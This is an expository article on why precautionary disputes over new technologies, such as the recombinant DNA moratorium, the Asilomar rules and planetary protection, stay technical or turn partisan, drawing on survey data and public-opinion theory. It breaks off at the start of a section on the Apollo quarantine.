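# Why some precautionary disputes over new technologies stay technical and others become partisan

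## How to tell a technical dispute from a factional one

A precautionary dispute is an argument over whether to restrict or delay a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. Molecular biologists had one in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and companies, researchers and governments are having one now over artificial intelligence. Others have concerned nuclear power, vaccines, and the chemicals and fuels that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. Space agencies have argued over planetary protection, the effort to avoid carrying microbes from Earth to other worlds or bringing any back. Virologists disagree about gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and biologists have debated mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Some of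 these disputes stayed with experts and regulators, while others became contests between political parties. Most of the evidence on parties comes from the United States, so the parties are usually the Democrats and the Republicans.

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on environment and development. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" (quoted for businesses in the UN Global Compact's *Principle 7*) and bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It leaves open questions such as how much evidence makes something a threat and who decides whether a measure is worth its cost, so two people can both accept precaution and still disagree about almost any particular technology. States widely recognise the Rio wording but have no uniform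 understanding of the principle, according to *The Precautionary Principle*, an explainer from IISD, a sustainable development institute.

A moratorium is a halt to a kind of work, usually until rules exist. Researchers can agree on one among themselves, a funder can impose one by withholding money, and a legislature can write one into law. Unlike with a permanent ban, people expect that the work could resume, though they may disagree about what has to happen first.

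### Bitter quarrels and party quarrels

In a technical dispute, people argue mainly over evidence and safeguards, and a person's party does not predict their position. In a factional dispute, people take the position of the organised camp they belong to, such as an industry or a movement. A partisan dispute is a factional dispute in which the camps are political parties.

A dispute can be bitter without being partisan. The Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer or relieve its symptoms. Two Mayo Clinic trials, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. In a 1995 handbook chapter, the social scientist Brian Martin and a co-author describe more than twenty years of fighting over the claim, including accusations of fraud and battles over publication and funding. The dispute did acquire camps, since Pauling drew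 support from the health food industry and the holistic health movement, but it never became a Democratic or Republican cause.

The public can also divide over a technology without dividing by party. *The New Food Fights* (Pew Research Center, 2016) found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. How much people cared about the subject did predict their answers. Of those who cared deeply, 75% thought the food was worse for health, compared with 17% of those with little or no concern. People who cared deeply made up 16% of each party. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found in April that neither party had much of an advantage on the related issue of food additives and pesticides, where 31% of voters trusted the Democrats more and 27% the Republicans. The gap was wider on vaccine policy, where the Democrats led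 by 41% to 25%.

Calling a dispute "technical" describes who lines up with whom, and does not mean that facts alone could settle it. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, gives the example of the Florida vote count in the 2000 presidential election. Although anyone could in principle add up the votes, somebody first had to decide which imperfectly punched ballots were valid. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule. Sarewitz argues that disagreements about values usually underlie the disagreements about data in environmental disputes, and that more research often gives each side more facts to use.

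A dispute can also stay technical and reach the wrong answer. Martin and the co-author set out one reading in which cancer specialists closed the vitamin C question by denying Pauling a professional platform and blocking further trials, without disproving his specific claims. Even if Pauling was wrong, experts who share a mistaken assumption and control the journals and grants can settle a question too early, with no political party involved. Nor does a partisan split imply that the evidence is evenly balanced, since one party's supporters may be right.

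### Four signs

The first of four things an outsider can check is the partisan gap in surveys, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. Gallup's *Partisan Gaps Expand Most on Government Power, Climate* (2023) compared answers to 24 questions over two decades, counting independents who lean towards a party among its supporters. The gap on whether to decrease immigration grew from 11 points in 2003 to 40 in 2023, according to Axios' *America's deepest partisan divides are getting deeper* (2023), which used the same data. Support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties while the gap stayed roughly constant, so opinion can change greatly without a change in partisanship. For comparison, Courthouse News reported a 2019 Pew survey of 9,895 adults in which the parties differed by an average of 39 points across a range of political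 questions and by 48 on climate change. Gallup also cautions that people tend to judge conditions more kindly when their own party holds the presidency, so a gap that persists through a change of president is better evidence than a single poll.

Votes in Congress are easier to find than good polling, but also easier to misread. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) counts a "party unity" vote whenever a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. In 2025 a record 85.3% of roll-call votes were party unity votes, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. Procedural votes and nominations inflate the figure, but a party-line vote on a technology bill is now to be expected whatever the bill contains. A vote that majorities of both parties support is much more informative. Repeated party-line votes on the same technology, with few defections, are also some evidence that the dispute is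 factional.

The third sign is the decision venue, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones define as the institutional location of authoritative decisions. It may be an agency, a legislature, a court or a funder. According to the glossary entry *Venues*, which quotes their definition, coalitions try to move a decision to wherever they expect to win, or at least to lose more slowly. Officials at an agency can spend years on test methods and exposure limits with few people watching, whereas legislators have to vote in public under a party label. A question that moves from the agency to the legislature may therefore be turning partisan before polls show any change. This sign is only rough, because a president can replace an agency's leaders and a legislature can pass a technical bill almost unanimously.

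The last sign is whom the news mentions. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) searched 6,985 American news stories from the first months of the pandemic for words referring to politicians and scientists. Newspapers mentioned politicians more often than scientists from mid-March 2020 onwards, while network television mentioned the two about equally, or scientists somewhat more, depending on the word list. Hart and colleagues call coverage politicized when politicians are prominent in it, which they note is not bad in itself, since politicians who agree on a response also make news. Coverage is polarized when the language around Republicans differs from the language around Democrats, which they measured with software that places passages on a scale according to their wording. COVID-19 coverage was polarized from the start. Chinn, Hart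 and Soroka (2020) found in *Politicization and Polarization in Climate Change News Content, 1985-2017* that climate coverage became more politicized and more polarized over decades.

The context in which scientists appear matters as well as their number. Climate Matters' *Experts and Pundits During Crisis on (TV) News* summarises a 2025 comparison in which American television gave scientists a larger share of appearances than German or Israeli television did, but in political contexts. When a presenter asks a virologist about the president's latest remark, for example, the virologist is taking part in a political story.

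The first sign can mislead. Suppose a company sells a lawn treatment containing engineered soil bacteria, and some biologists fear the bacteria will spread to farmland. A pollster interviews equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

| Invented poll | Democrats | Republicans | Both together | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about the bacteria | 72% | 68% | 70% | 4 points |
| Want federal regulators to halt sales until testing ends | 74% | 34% | 54% | 40 points |

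The parties are 40 points apart on the question a legislature would vote on. A headline reporting that 70% of the public is worried would be accurate but would hide this split, and a campaigner might conclude from it that the issue isn't partisan. The combined figure of 54% hides the split too, because 55% of one party and 53% of the other would produce the same number. Many of the worried Republicans may distrust federal regulators and might support warning labels or a right to sue, so it would be a mistake to read the second row as a disagreement about bacteria. The pollster would have to ask about those remedies separately.

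Regulation does not always divide people along party lines. In 2025 the Washington Examiner reported on a survey of parents in which 90% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats supported more government regulation of dyes and chemical additives in food.

### How division spreads

Researchers have two main accounts of how a dispute comes to divide ordinary people who have never studied it. One is that people follow elite cues, signals from politicians or other prominent figures that supporters and opponents use to decide which side to take. Few people have time to read the literature on soil bacteria, so they borrow a judgment from someone they trust. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes party as among the most stable and pervasive of these shortcuts. If party leaders say nothing about a technology, their supporters have no cue to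 follow. If leaders of the two parties take opposite sides, their supporters' views can diverge without anyone looking at new evidence. Guber notes that the shortcut is often sensible, but that people who apply it automatically seldom check whether the cue was accurate.

The other account is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep one in line with one's group. Kahan (2016) notes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that one citizen's belief about the climate has practically no effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect that citizen's standing among friends and colleagues once a position has become what Kahan calls a "badge of membership". It can then be rational for the individual to credit evidence that fits the group's view and find fault with the rest. People do this without being aware of it.

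Kahan puts this in terms of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = revised odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much more consistent new evidence is with a hypothesis than with the alternative. Someone who thinks the bacteria are as likely to spread as not has odds of 1:1. A study three times as consistent with spreading as with not spreading should move that person to 3:1. In identity-protective cognition, the person sets the ratio according to how the conclusion would affect their place in the group. If believing in the danger would bring them into conflict with their friends, they may decide that the study was badly done, give it a ratio of 1, and stay at 1:1.

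A partisan gap can grow after new evidence comes out even when both sides treat that evidence identically, so a growing gap is not proof of biased reasoning. Kahan imagines two people who both give a climate study a weight of 3, meaning that each multiplies their prior odds by 3. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5:1 that humans are causing climate change and moves to 1.5:1, so she now thinks it more likely than not. Rita, a Republican, moves from 0.01:1 to 0.03:1 and still thinks it very unlikely. A yes-or-no poll would record a wider partisan gap because only Daphne's answer would change.

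The two accounts are compatible, since a politician's cue may be what first makes a position a sign of group membership. But they suggest different outcomes when leaders change their message. Many supporters should follow if they are mainly taking cues, but they may stop trusting those leaders if they are protecting their place in a group. Much of the evidence on cues concerns climate change, while a comparison of the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines is relevant to identity protection.

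### Six questions for each case

Neither account explains why parties divide over some technologies and not others. Asking the same six questions about every case helps in looking for the reason.

1. Who decides? The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values shape perceptions of risk, attributes much of the difference between the calm reception of one vaccine and the uproar over another to whether health officials or state legislatures handled them.
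2. Who bears the cost of restriction, and who gains? Guber recalls that two sociologists, Riley Dunlap and Richard Gale, predicted in 1974 that business would not willingly accept the costs of environmental protection, at a time when both parties still supported it.
3. Who speaks in public? In Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People*, a classic of American political science, the outcome of a conflict depends on how far the audience becomes involved. Experts who take an argument to the public may gain allies, but they lose control over who joins in.
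4. Is there a harm with someone to blame? A culprit makes a story easier to tell, though it need not divide the parties. For Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is* (2026), pollsters asked voters whom they blamed most for unsafe food, and 44% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans named large food corporations.
5. Does the issue connect to a question that already divides the parties, such as the size of government or sexual morality? There are more of these than there used to be. Guber describes "conflict extension", in which the parties have come to disagree on nearly everything, so that a new technology has more old quarrels to get caught up in.
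6. Do companies or groups with a stake in the outcome run a political campaign? The forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) argues that climate change divided Americans because carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which then spent heavily to mark the issue as left-wing. The essay also blames the fit between those remedies and what the left already wanted, which belongs under the previous question.

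The eight cases were chosen after their outcomes, or their outcomes so far, were publicly known, which makes it easy to find a feature that seems to explain them all. Six yes-or-no questions also allow 64 combinations of answers, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them.

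## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), lives in the human gut. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, giving Mertz material to study how the virus turns cells cancerous. That June she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might carry the viral genes into people, and he telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, and in the autumn he postponed that part of the work. This account comes from a history, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson, a physician, became director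 of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, in 1975.

There was little evidence either way. Several million people had already received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no apparent change in their cancer rates, though nobody had yet done a thorough study.

The technique soon became much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used a single enzyme to cut and join plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the result into E. coli. Boyer described the method in June at a Gordon Conference, an informal research meeting. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the journal *Science* published their letter in September. The Academy put Berg in charge. In July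 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a second letter, now usually called the Berg letter, asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

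*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that scientists everywhere kept to this moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it. Not all of them liked it. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wrote to *Nature* that he wished the Americans had presented their statement "less pompously". James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the letter but was soon calling himself a "jackass" for doing so, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine Distillations. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, thought the restrictions should be tighter and stopped some of his own experiments.

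### Asilomar and the containment rules

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Grace notes that the organisers had excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda. That left the question of what experiments could resume and with what precautions.

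Since nobody could measure the risks, the working groups reasoned from scenarios. One group put all "shotgun" experiments, which expose bacteria to pieces of an animal's entire DNA, in the highest hazard class. It regarded mammalian DNA as the most suspect because it seemed more likely to contain something that could infect people. The discussion was close to deadlock when Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed for biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an accidental release need not cause an outbreak. On the third evening, several lawyers explained what might happen in court if somebody fell ill. They "put the fear of God into the audience", Berg recalled. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson,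 Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had voiced concern about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation".

The statement sorted experiments into four tiers by estimated risk and matched each tier to a level of containment. Putting frog genes into a bacterial cell ranked as relatively harmless, while putting cancer-causing genes into a human virus ranked as hazardous. In the NIH guidelines that followed, physical containment levels ran from P1, little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility designed to keep dangerous organisms in. Researchers also had to use weakened strains of E. coli, so an accident would have to involve the failure of two separate barriers (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). The accuracy of the tiers depended on guesses about risk, and the organisers recommended continuous review so that NIH could tighten or loosen the rules as evidence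 arrived.

The new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Fredrickson issued the full guidelines in June 1976. They were not law, and at first they bound only researchers whom NIH funded. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how an interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies that funded such research to require compliance as well. Each agency could enforce the rules against anyone it funded. In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters argues that uniform guidelines could work because most of the field's funding was federal and scientists knew that a violation could put their grants at risk. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients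 with recombinant DNA. The resulting penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years.

Companies had no such obligation. Most chose to comply, but even an academic laboratory in San Francisco broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

### The Cambridge hearings

In 1976 Harvard University applied for permission to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long quarrelled with the university and told the press that its scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster. The city council's hearing began on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and lasted until one in the morning. Scientists from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and NIH explained the research to a packed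 room. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, had drawn residents to the hearing with a flyer warning of "new and possibly dangerous forms of bacteria".

Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months, and set up a citizens' review board. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* describes the halt as covering research at the P3 level, the second strictest. The board's eight members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates, David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. They then recommended allowing the research. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and passed an ordinance permitting the work under standards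 only slightly stricter than NIH's.

Eight residents with no stake in molecular biology studied the question for months and reached a conclusion close to that of the molecular biologists. That is some evidence that the containment rules were reasonable, although the board only had to judge existing guidelines. Cambridge was divided, but between the university and its critics in the city, and Harvard's own scientists were on both sides.

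Maryland and New York then passed state laws, and towns including Berkeley and Princeton adopted their own rules (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*). University administrators began to worry that researchers would face different requirements in every city.

### Sixteen bills and no law

By the spring of 1977, almost everyone expected a federal law. The Environmental Law Reporter wrote that the only important questions left were how broad and how strict it would be. The NIH guidelines did not cover private research, which was the obvious gap to fill. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, went further and proposed an 11-member national commission to regulate and license laboratories. Six members would have to be non-biologists, although Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* pointed out that they could still come from medicine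 or the physical sciences. Inspectors would visit laboratories, and scientists who broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* complained. The main House bill, H.R. 11192, was milder and would have extended the NIH guidelines to everybody.

Spivak and colleagues list 16 measures on recombinant DNA from 1977 and 1978, with the party of each sponsor and cosponsor. All 16 lead sponsors were Democrats. Nine measures had no cosponsors, and six of the other seven had at least one Republican cosponsor. The columns add up to 62 Democratic cosponsorships and 15 Republican ones, so Republicans supplied about a fifth of the total while holding about a third of the House. Democrats were therefore somewhat keener to regulate, but they also controlled both chambers and every committee, and the majority party usually introduces the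 bills that matter. Kennedy's 1975 bill for a commission to study scientific advances had two Republican cosponsors and passed the Senate but died in the House.

The dissent in committee is more informative, because it came mainly from Democrats. The catalogue entry for the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Recombinant DNA act* (1978) names six members who filed dissenting views when the committee approved H.R. 11192 in March 1978. Five were Democrats, including Henry Waxman and Barbara Mikulski, and the sixth was Marc Marks, a Pennsylvania Republican. Democrats had also written the bill, and the committee's Democratic chairman, Harley Staggers, had brought it to a vote.

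The committee was divided over preemption, the displacement of state and local laws by a federal law on the same subject. Under the House bill, a town could keep stricter rules only if it needed them to protect local health or the environment. After its experience in Cambridge, Harvard badly wanted this clause. It and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation, opposed the clause. By this stage the dispute was partly factional, with universities on one side and environmentalists on the other. Staggers took a voice vote, so there is no roll call to show whether votes on the clause followed party lines. An environmental lobbyist told Chira, who covered the vote for Harvard's student newspaper in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, that Marks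 had asked for a roll call and Staggers had ignored him. A consultant for Harvard said that Staggers had probably not heard the request.

Neither major bill reached the floor. Kennedy believed that towns should be free to set stricter standards, but many influential senators wanted federal rules to override local ones, and Harvard would not accept a bill that didn't do this. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* quotes congressional aides who said that Kennedy was losing interest in his own bill by June 1978. Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson III had already asked the health secretary to extend the guidelines to everyone under existing public health law, but the department's lawyers doubted that the secretary had the authority.

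Scientists had meanwhile organised against the bills. Berg, whose letter had started the process, told Congress that proposals to govern the "content and methods of scientific enquiry" would stifle creativity and drive young people out of the field. Many researchers testified that they had exaggerated the danger at first, and NIH was preparing to relax its rules. Legislators therefore had less and less reason to settle their difficult argument about preemption. If they did nothing, the guidelines would still cover most of the people doing the work. A much weaker bill in 1980, which would only have required private laboratories to notify the government of their activities, also failed.

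### Why the parties did not divide

The dispute reached national television, several city councils and four congressional committees without dividing Democrats from Republicans. NIH's position as the field's dominant public funder helps to explain why Congress passed no law. NIH could write rules within months and enforce them, so an agency made the decisions for most researchers and Congress had only the private sector to argue about. NIH's role is a weaker explanation for the lack of a party split, because NIH was also at the centre of a later dispute that did divide the parties. From 1998, Congress argued over federal money for research on embryonic stem cells. Spivak and colleagues classified the stem cell bills by which party supplied most of the sponsors. Of the bills that would have restricted the research, nine were Republican, three were mixed and none was Democratic. Stem cell research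 involved destroying human embryos, which connected it directly to abortion, whereas putting frog genes into gut bacteria had no connection to anything the parties were already fighting about. The comparison is imperfect, since the parties had also moved further apart in general by then.

Some people already had money at stake during the dispute over recombinant DNA. Yi shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, and pharmaceutical companies were researching the technology intensively by the time the House committee voted. But there was no established industry that stood to lose heavily from regulation and had the political connections to fight it. The restrictions mainly affected academic biologists, who lobbied through their universities and didn't ask voters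 to take sides. The later fight over crops suggests that a company selling modified seed to farmers would have been in a different position.

The narrow agenda at Asilomar may have helped keep the dispute from becoming partisan. The organisers set aside weapons and human genetic engineering, which left the scientists with a question they could answer in four days. People with opposite views on eugenics can agree on how to seal a laboratory. But the excluded subjects came back as soon as the public joined in. On a PBS programme in March 1977, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer warned of "genetic engineering of people" and said the real issue was whether to do the research at all. The political parties still didn't take sides, so excluding these subjects cannot have been essential, at least not after 1975.

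The last explanation is that the danger came to look smaller before politicians had much reason to commit themselves. Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. A 1977 meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, led experts to conclude that there was no serious danger of K-12 becoming an epidemic germ. This mattered because about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain.

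Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH ran the best-known experiment on the risks. They chose polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice so easily that even a tiny dose should be detectable. They joined its DNA to a plasmid and put the plasmid into a weakened strain of K-12. They fed the living bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus, which would indicate infection. In results published in 1979, mice given living bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. This was a reassuring result from something close to a direct test of Pollack's fear from 1971. But the experiment covered only one virus in one weakened host, so it could not settle what might happen with a gene for a toxin or with a hardier bacterium.

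NIH loosened the guidelines in stages. It issued a first revision in December 1978, lowered the containment requirements for many E. coli K-12 experiments in January 1980, and exempted research with K-12 in July 1981. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary. In February 1982, the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to simplify them but keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

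The timing fits this explanation better than the others, although the experiment most often cited for it came too late to affect Congress. The Senate bill had stalled by late 1977, after expert opinion had changed but more than a year before the polyoma results. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained in 1978 that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no programme to assess the risks. He had a point about the order of events, since Johnson's chronology shows that NIH proposed a plan for such a programme in April 1979, more than three months after the first revision took effect. The rules contributed to the delay because, in Fredrickson's view, they restricted experiments so severely that they hampered efforts to assess the danger.

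Luck also played a part, since none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared 15 years later. If a laboratory worker had caught a recombinant infection in 1977, politicians would have had a victim to talk about and an agency to blame, and the dispute might have become partisan.

### Who was in the room

Critics objected to the Asilomar conference before it was over. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from members of Science for the People, among them Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The signers did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a decision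 for society. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private.

Historians have since developed the charge. Yi places the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky among those who found the conference too technocratic, because it treated a social question as a problem of containment and left out people the technology might affect. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argued that political and commercial pressure did more than new evidence to relax the controls. On this view, exclusion produced the calm that followed. If only molecular biologists decide what counts as a risk, a dispute can look technical because the people who would have objected on other grounds were never invited.

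The organisers gave a largely practical answer. Baltimore opened the meeting by telling participants that they were there for their expertise and that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Berg told PBS viewers in 1977 that calling for caution had been the right thing to do "in that time and place", though he declined to say whether he would do it again. Walters, who later served on the NIH committee, concedes that the invitation list was narrow but regards this as a detail. He estimates that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most, and he points out that the committee met in public and published its records from the start. NIH also made a partial concession in December 1978, when it added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

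The critics have the better case on who should decide, but the Cambridge board's experience suggests that wider participation would not have changed the containment rules much. The board's task was to judge the safety of the research, so its experience is no guide to patents, corporate influence on universities or the engineering of human beings. A citizens' panel asked to address those questions too might well have wanted restrictions that the biologists never considered.

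On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the guidelines. Research would no longer fall under a separate set of rules because it involved recombinant DNA. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves natural disease organisms, genetically modified cells or organisms other than plants, toxins or prions. Low-risk work would need less paperwork. As in 1976, NIH would enforce the rules through its funding. Any institution that takes NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever paid for it, starting six months after NIH publishes a final version. In a comment period that ended on 19 October, NIH also asked the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, where the 1978 House bill would have made compliance compulsory.

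## Planetary protection from the 1950s to private missions

Joshua Lederberg, who voted against the Asilomar statement in 1975, had argued for strict precautions in space exploration fifteen years earlier. He led a panel of scientists advising on the search for life beyond Earth, and he wanted NASA to prevent forward contamination, in which probes carry microbes to other worlds. He was nearly as concerned about backward contamination, in which a returning spacecraft brings alien organisms to Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a much more junior member of the panel, agreed with him. The biologist Norman Horowitz disagreed, writing to Lederberg in 1960 that the risk from alien germs was minor compared with the "potential benefits to mankind of unhampered traffic with the planets". Lederberg and Sagan prevailed, according to *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*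 (2018), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

Backward contamination could in principle harm anyone on Earth, while forward contamination mainly threatens research. In *Mars Is Coming to Earth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lal and Trauberman (2020) imagine a rover finding E. coli on Mars. Scientists would have to work out whether it was Martian or had come from the gut of an engineer who built the rover.

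### From a scientists' worry to a treaty

The International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate precautions in 1956, a year before the first satellite. In 1958 an international council of scientific unions created the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which has maintained the international guidelines ever since. NASA told its centres in 1959 to sterilise their probes, and soon learned that this could make them less reliable. It heated the parts of its Ranger 3 Moon probe to 125°C for 24 hours. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 all failed in 1962, and a board of inquiry recommended giving up heat sterilisation for the rest of the series.

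NASA's 1963 policy set different requirements for the Moon, Mars and Venus. Lunar craft needed only clean assembly rooms and a surface disinfectant. A flight to Mars had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident, and NASA would sterilise anything meant to land there. The limit for Venus was 1 in 100. COSPAR followed with its own numerical framework in 1964. The National Academies found that practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines were based on NASA's science and policy.

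The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 turned the general aim into law. Article IX requires states to explore space so as to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and "adverse changes" to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but it defines neither phrase. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. COSPAR's guidelines are voluntary, but for five decades states have treated following them as a way to comply with the treaty.

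### The contamination formula

In 1965 Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published a formula for the probability of contaminating a planet:

P<sub>c</sub> = N<sub>0</sub> × R × P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>R</sub> × P<sub>g</sub>

The calculation multiplies the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the proportion that gets past each obstacle. The National Academies note that studies group these factors differently. The table uses invented values for a Mars lander.

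| Factor | Meaning | Value | Microbes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| N<sub>0</sub> | Microbes on the spacecraft at the start | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| R | Share left after cleaning and the conditions before and after launch | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| P<sub>S</sub> | Chance that one of these survives further exposure, such as to ultraviolet light | 0.1 | 300 |
| P<sub>I</sub> | Chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface | 1 | 300 |
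| P<sub>R</sub> | Chance that a surviving microbe gets out of the spacecraft | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| P<sub>g</sub> | Chance that a released microbe grows | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |

The result is the expected number of microbes that grow, so it could exceed 1 for a dirty enough spacecraft. When it is very small, it nearly equals the probability that any microbe grows at all, as the National Academies explain in a similar calculation for Jupiter's moon Europa. The invented lander therefore has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars.

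Whether that is acceptable depends on how regulators state the limit. The National Academies describe a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each mission, which the lander meets. But before 1978 COSPAR's criterion was 1 in 1,000 for each planet, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*. One study from 1967 projected 64 flights towards Mars by 2000. If they had shared the planet's allowance equally, each would have had a limit of about 1 in 64,000, which the lander would have exceeded.

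The weak point was P<sub>g</sub>, the chance of growth. Nobody had grown anything on Mars, so scientists had to guess. The National Academies' *History of Recommended Values for Probability of Growth* records estimates between 1964 and 1978 that varied by ten orders of magnitude. In the example, raising P<sub>g</sub> from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 puts the lander over the mission limit. A panel could therefore make almost any spacecraft pass or fail by changing an estimate that nobody could check.

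NASA revised its approach in 1982, and COSPAR followed in 1984. Planners would look up the destination and type of mission instead of calculating a probability for every flight. The current policy, COSPAR (2026), has five categories. Category I covers places of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as certain asteroids. Category II, which mostly requires documentation, covers places of interest where contamination is unlikely to spoil later research, including Venus and the Moon. Orbiters and flybys of Mars or an icy world such as Europa normally fall in Category III, and landers in Category IV. Any mission that brings material back also falls in Category V.

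A Mars lander that is not looking for living organisms may carry up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Technicians sample the surfaces, heat the samples to 80°C for 15 minutes to kill everything except hardy spores, and count what grows in a dish over 72 hours. If the lander will look for life, the limit is 30 spores, either for the whole lander or for the parts that handle Martian samples.

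Planetary protection still relied partly on probability calculations. The spore limits came from the earlier calculations, and NASA returned to a calculated limit for Europa after an advisory committee recommended one in 2000, with two members dissenting. Another committee concluded in 2012 that the method was not scientifically defensible and proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. NASA did not adopt the proposal or give a formal written reply. The *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) shows that NASA's mission to Europa still had to keep the chance of contaminating liquid water there below 1 in 10,000.

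### The Apollo quarantine

The Apollo Moon landings were the first serious test of the rules on backward contamination. A committee of 12 people, half of them from NASA, oversaw the precautions. It aimed to protect public health, agriculture and the lunar samples, and to disrupt the Apollo programme as little as possible.

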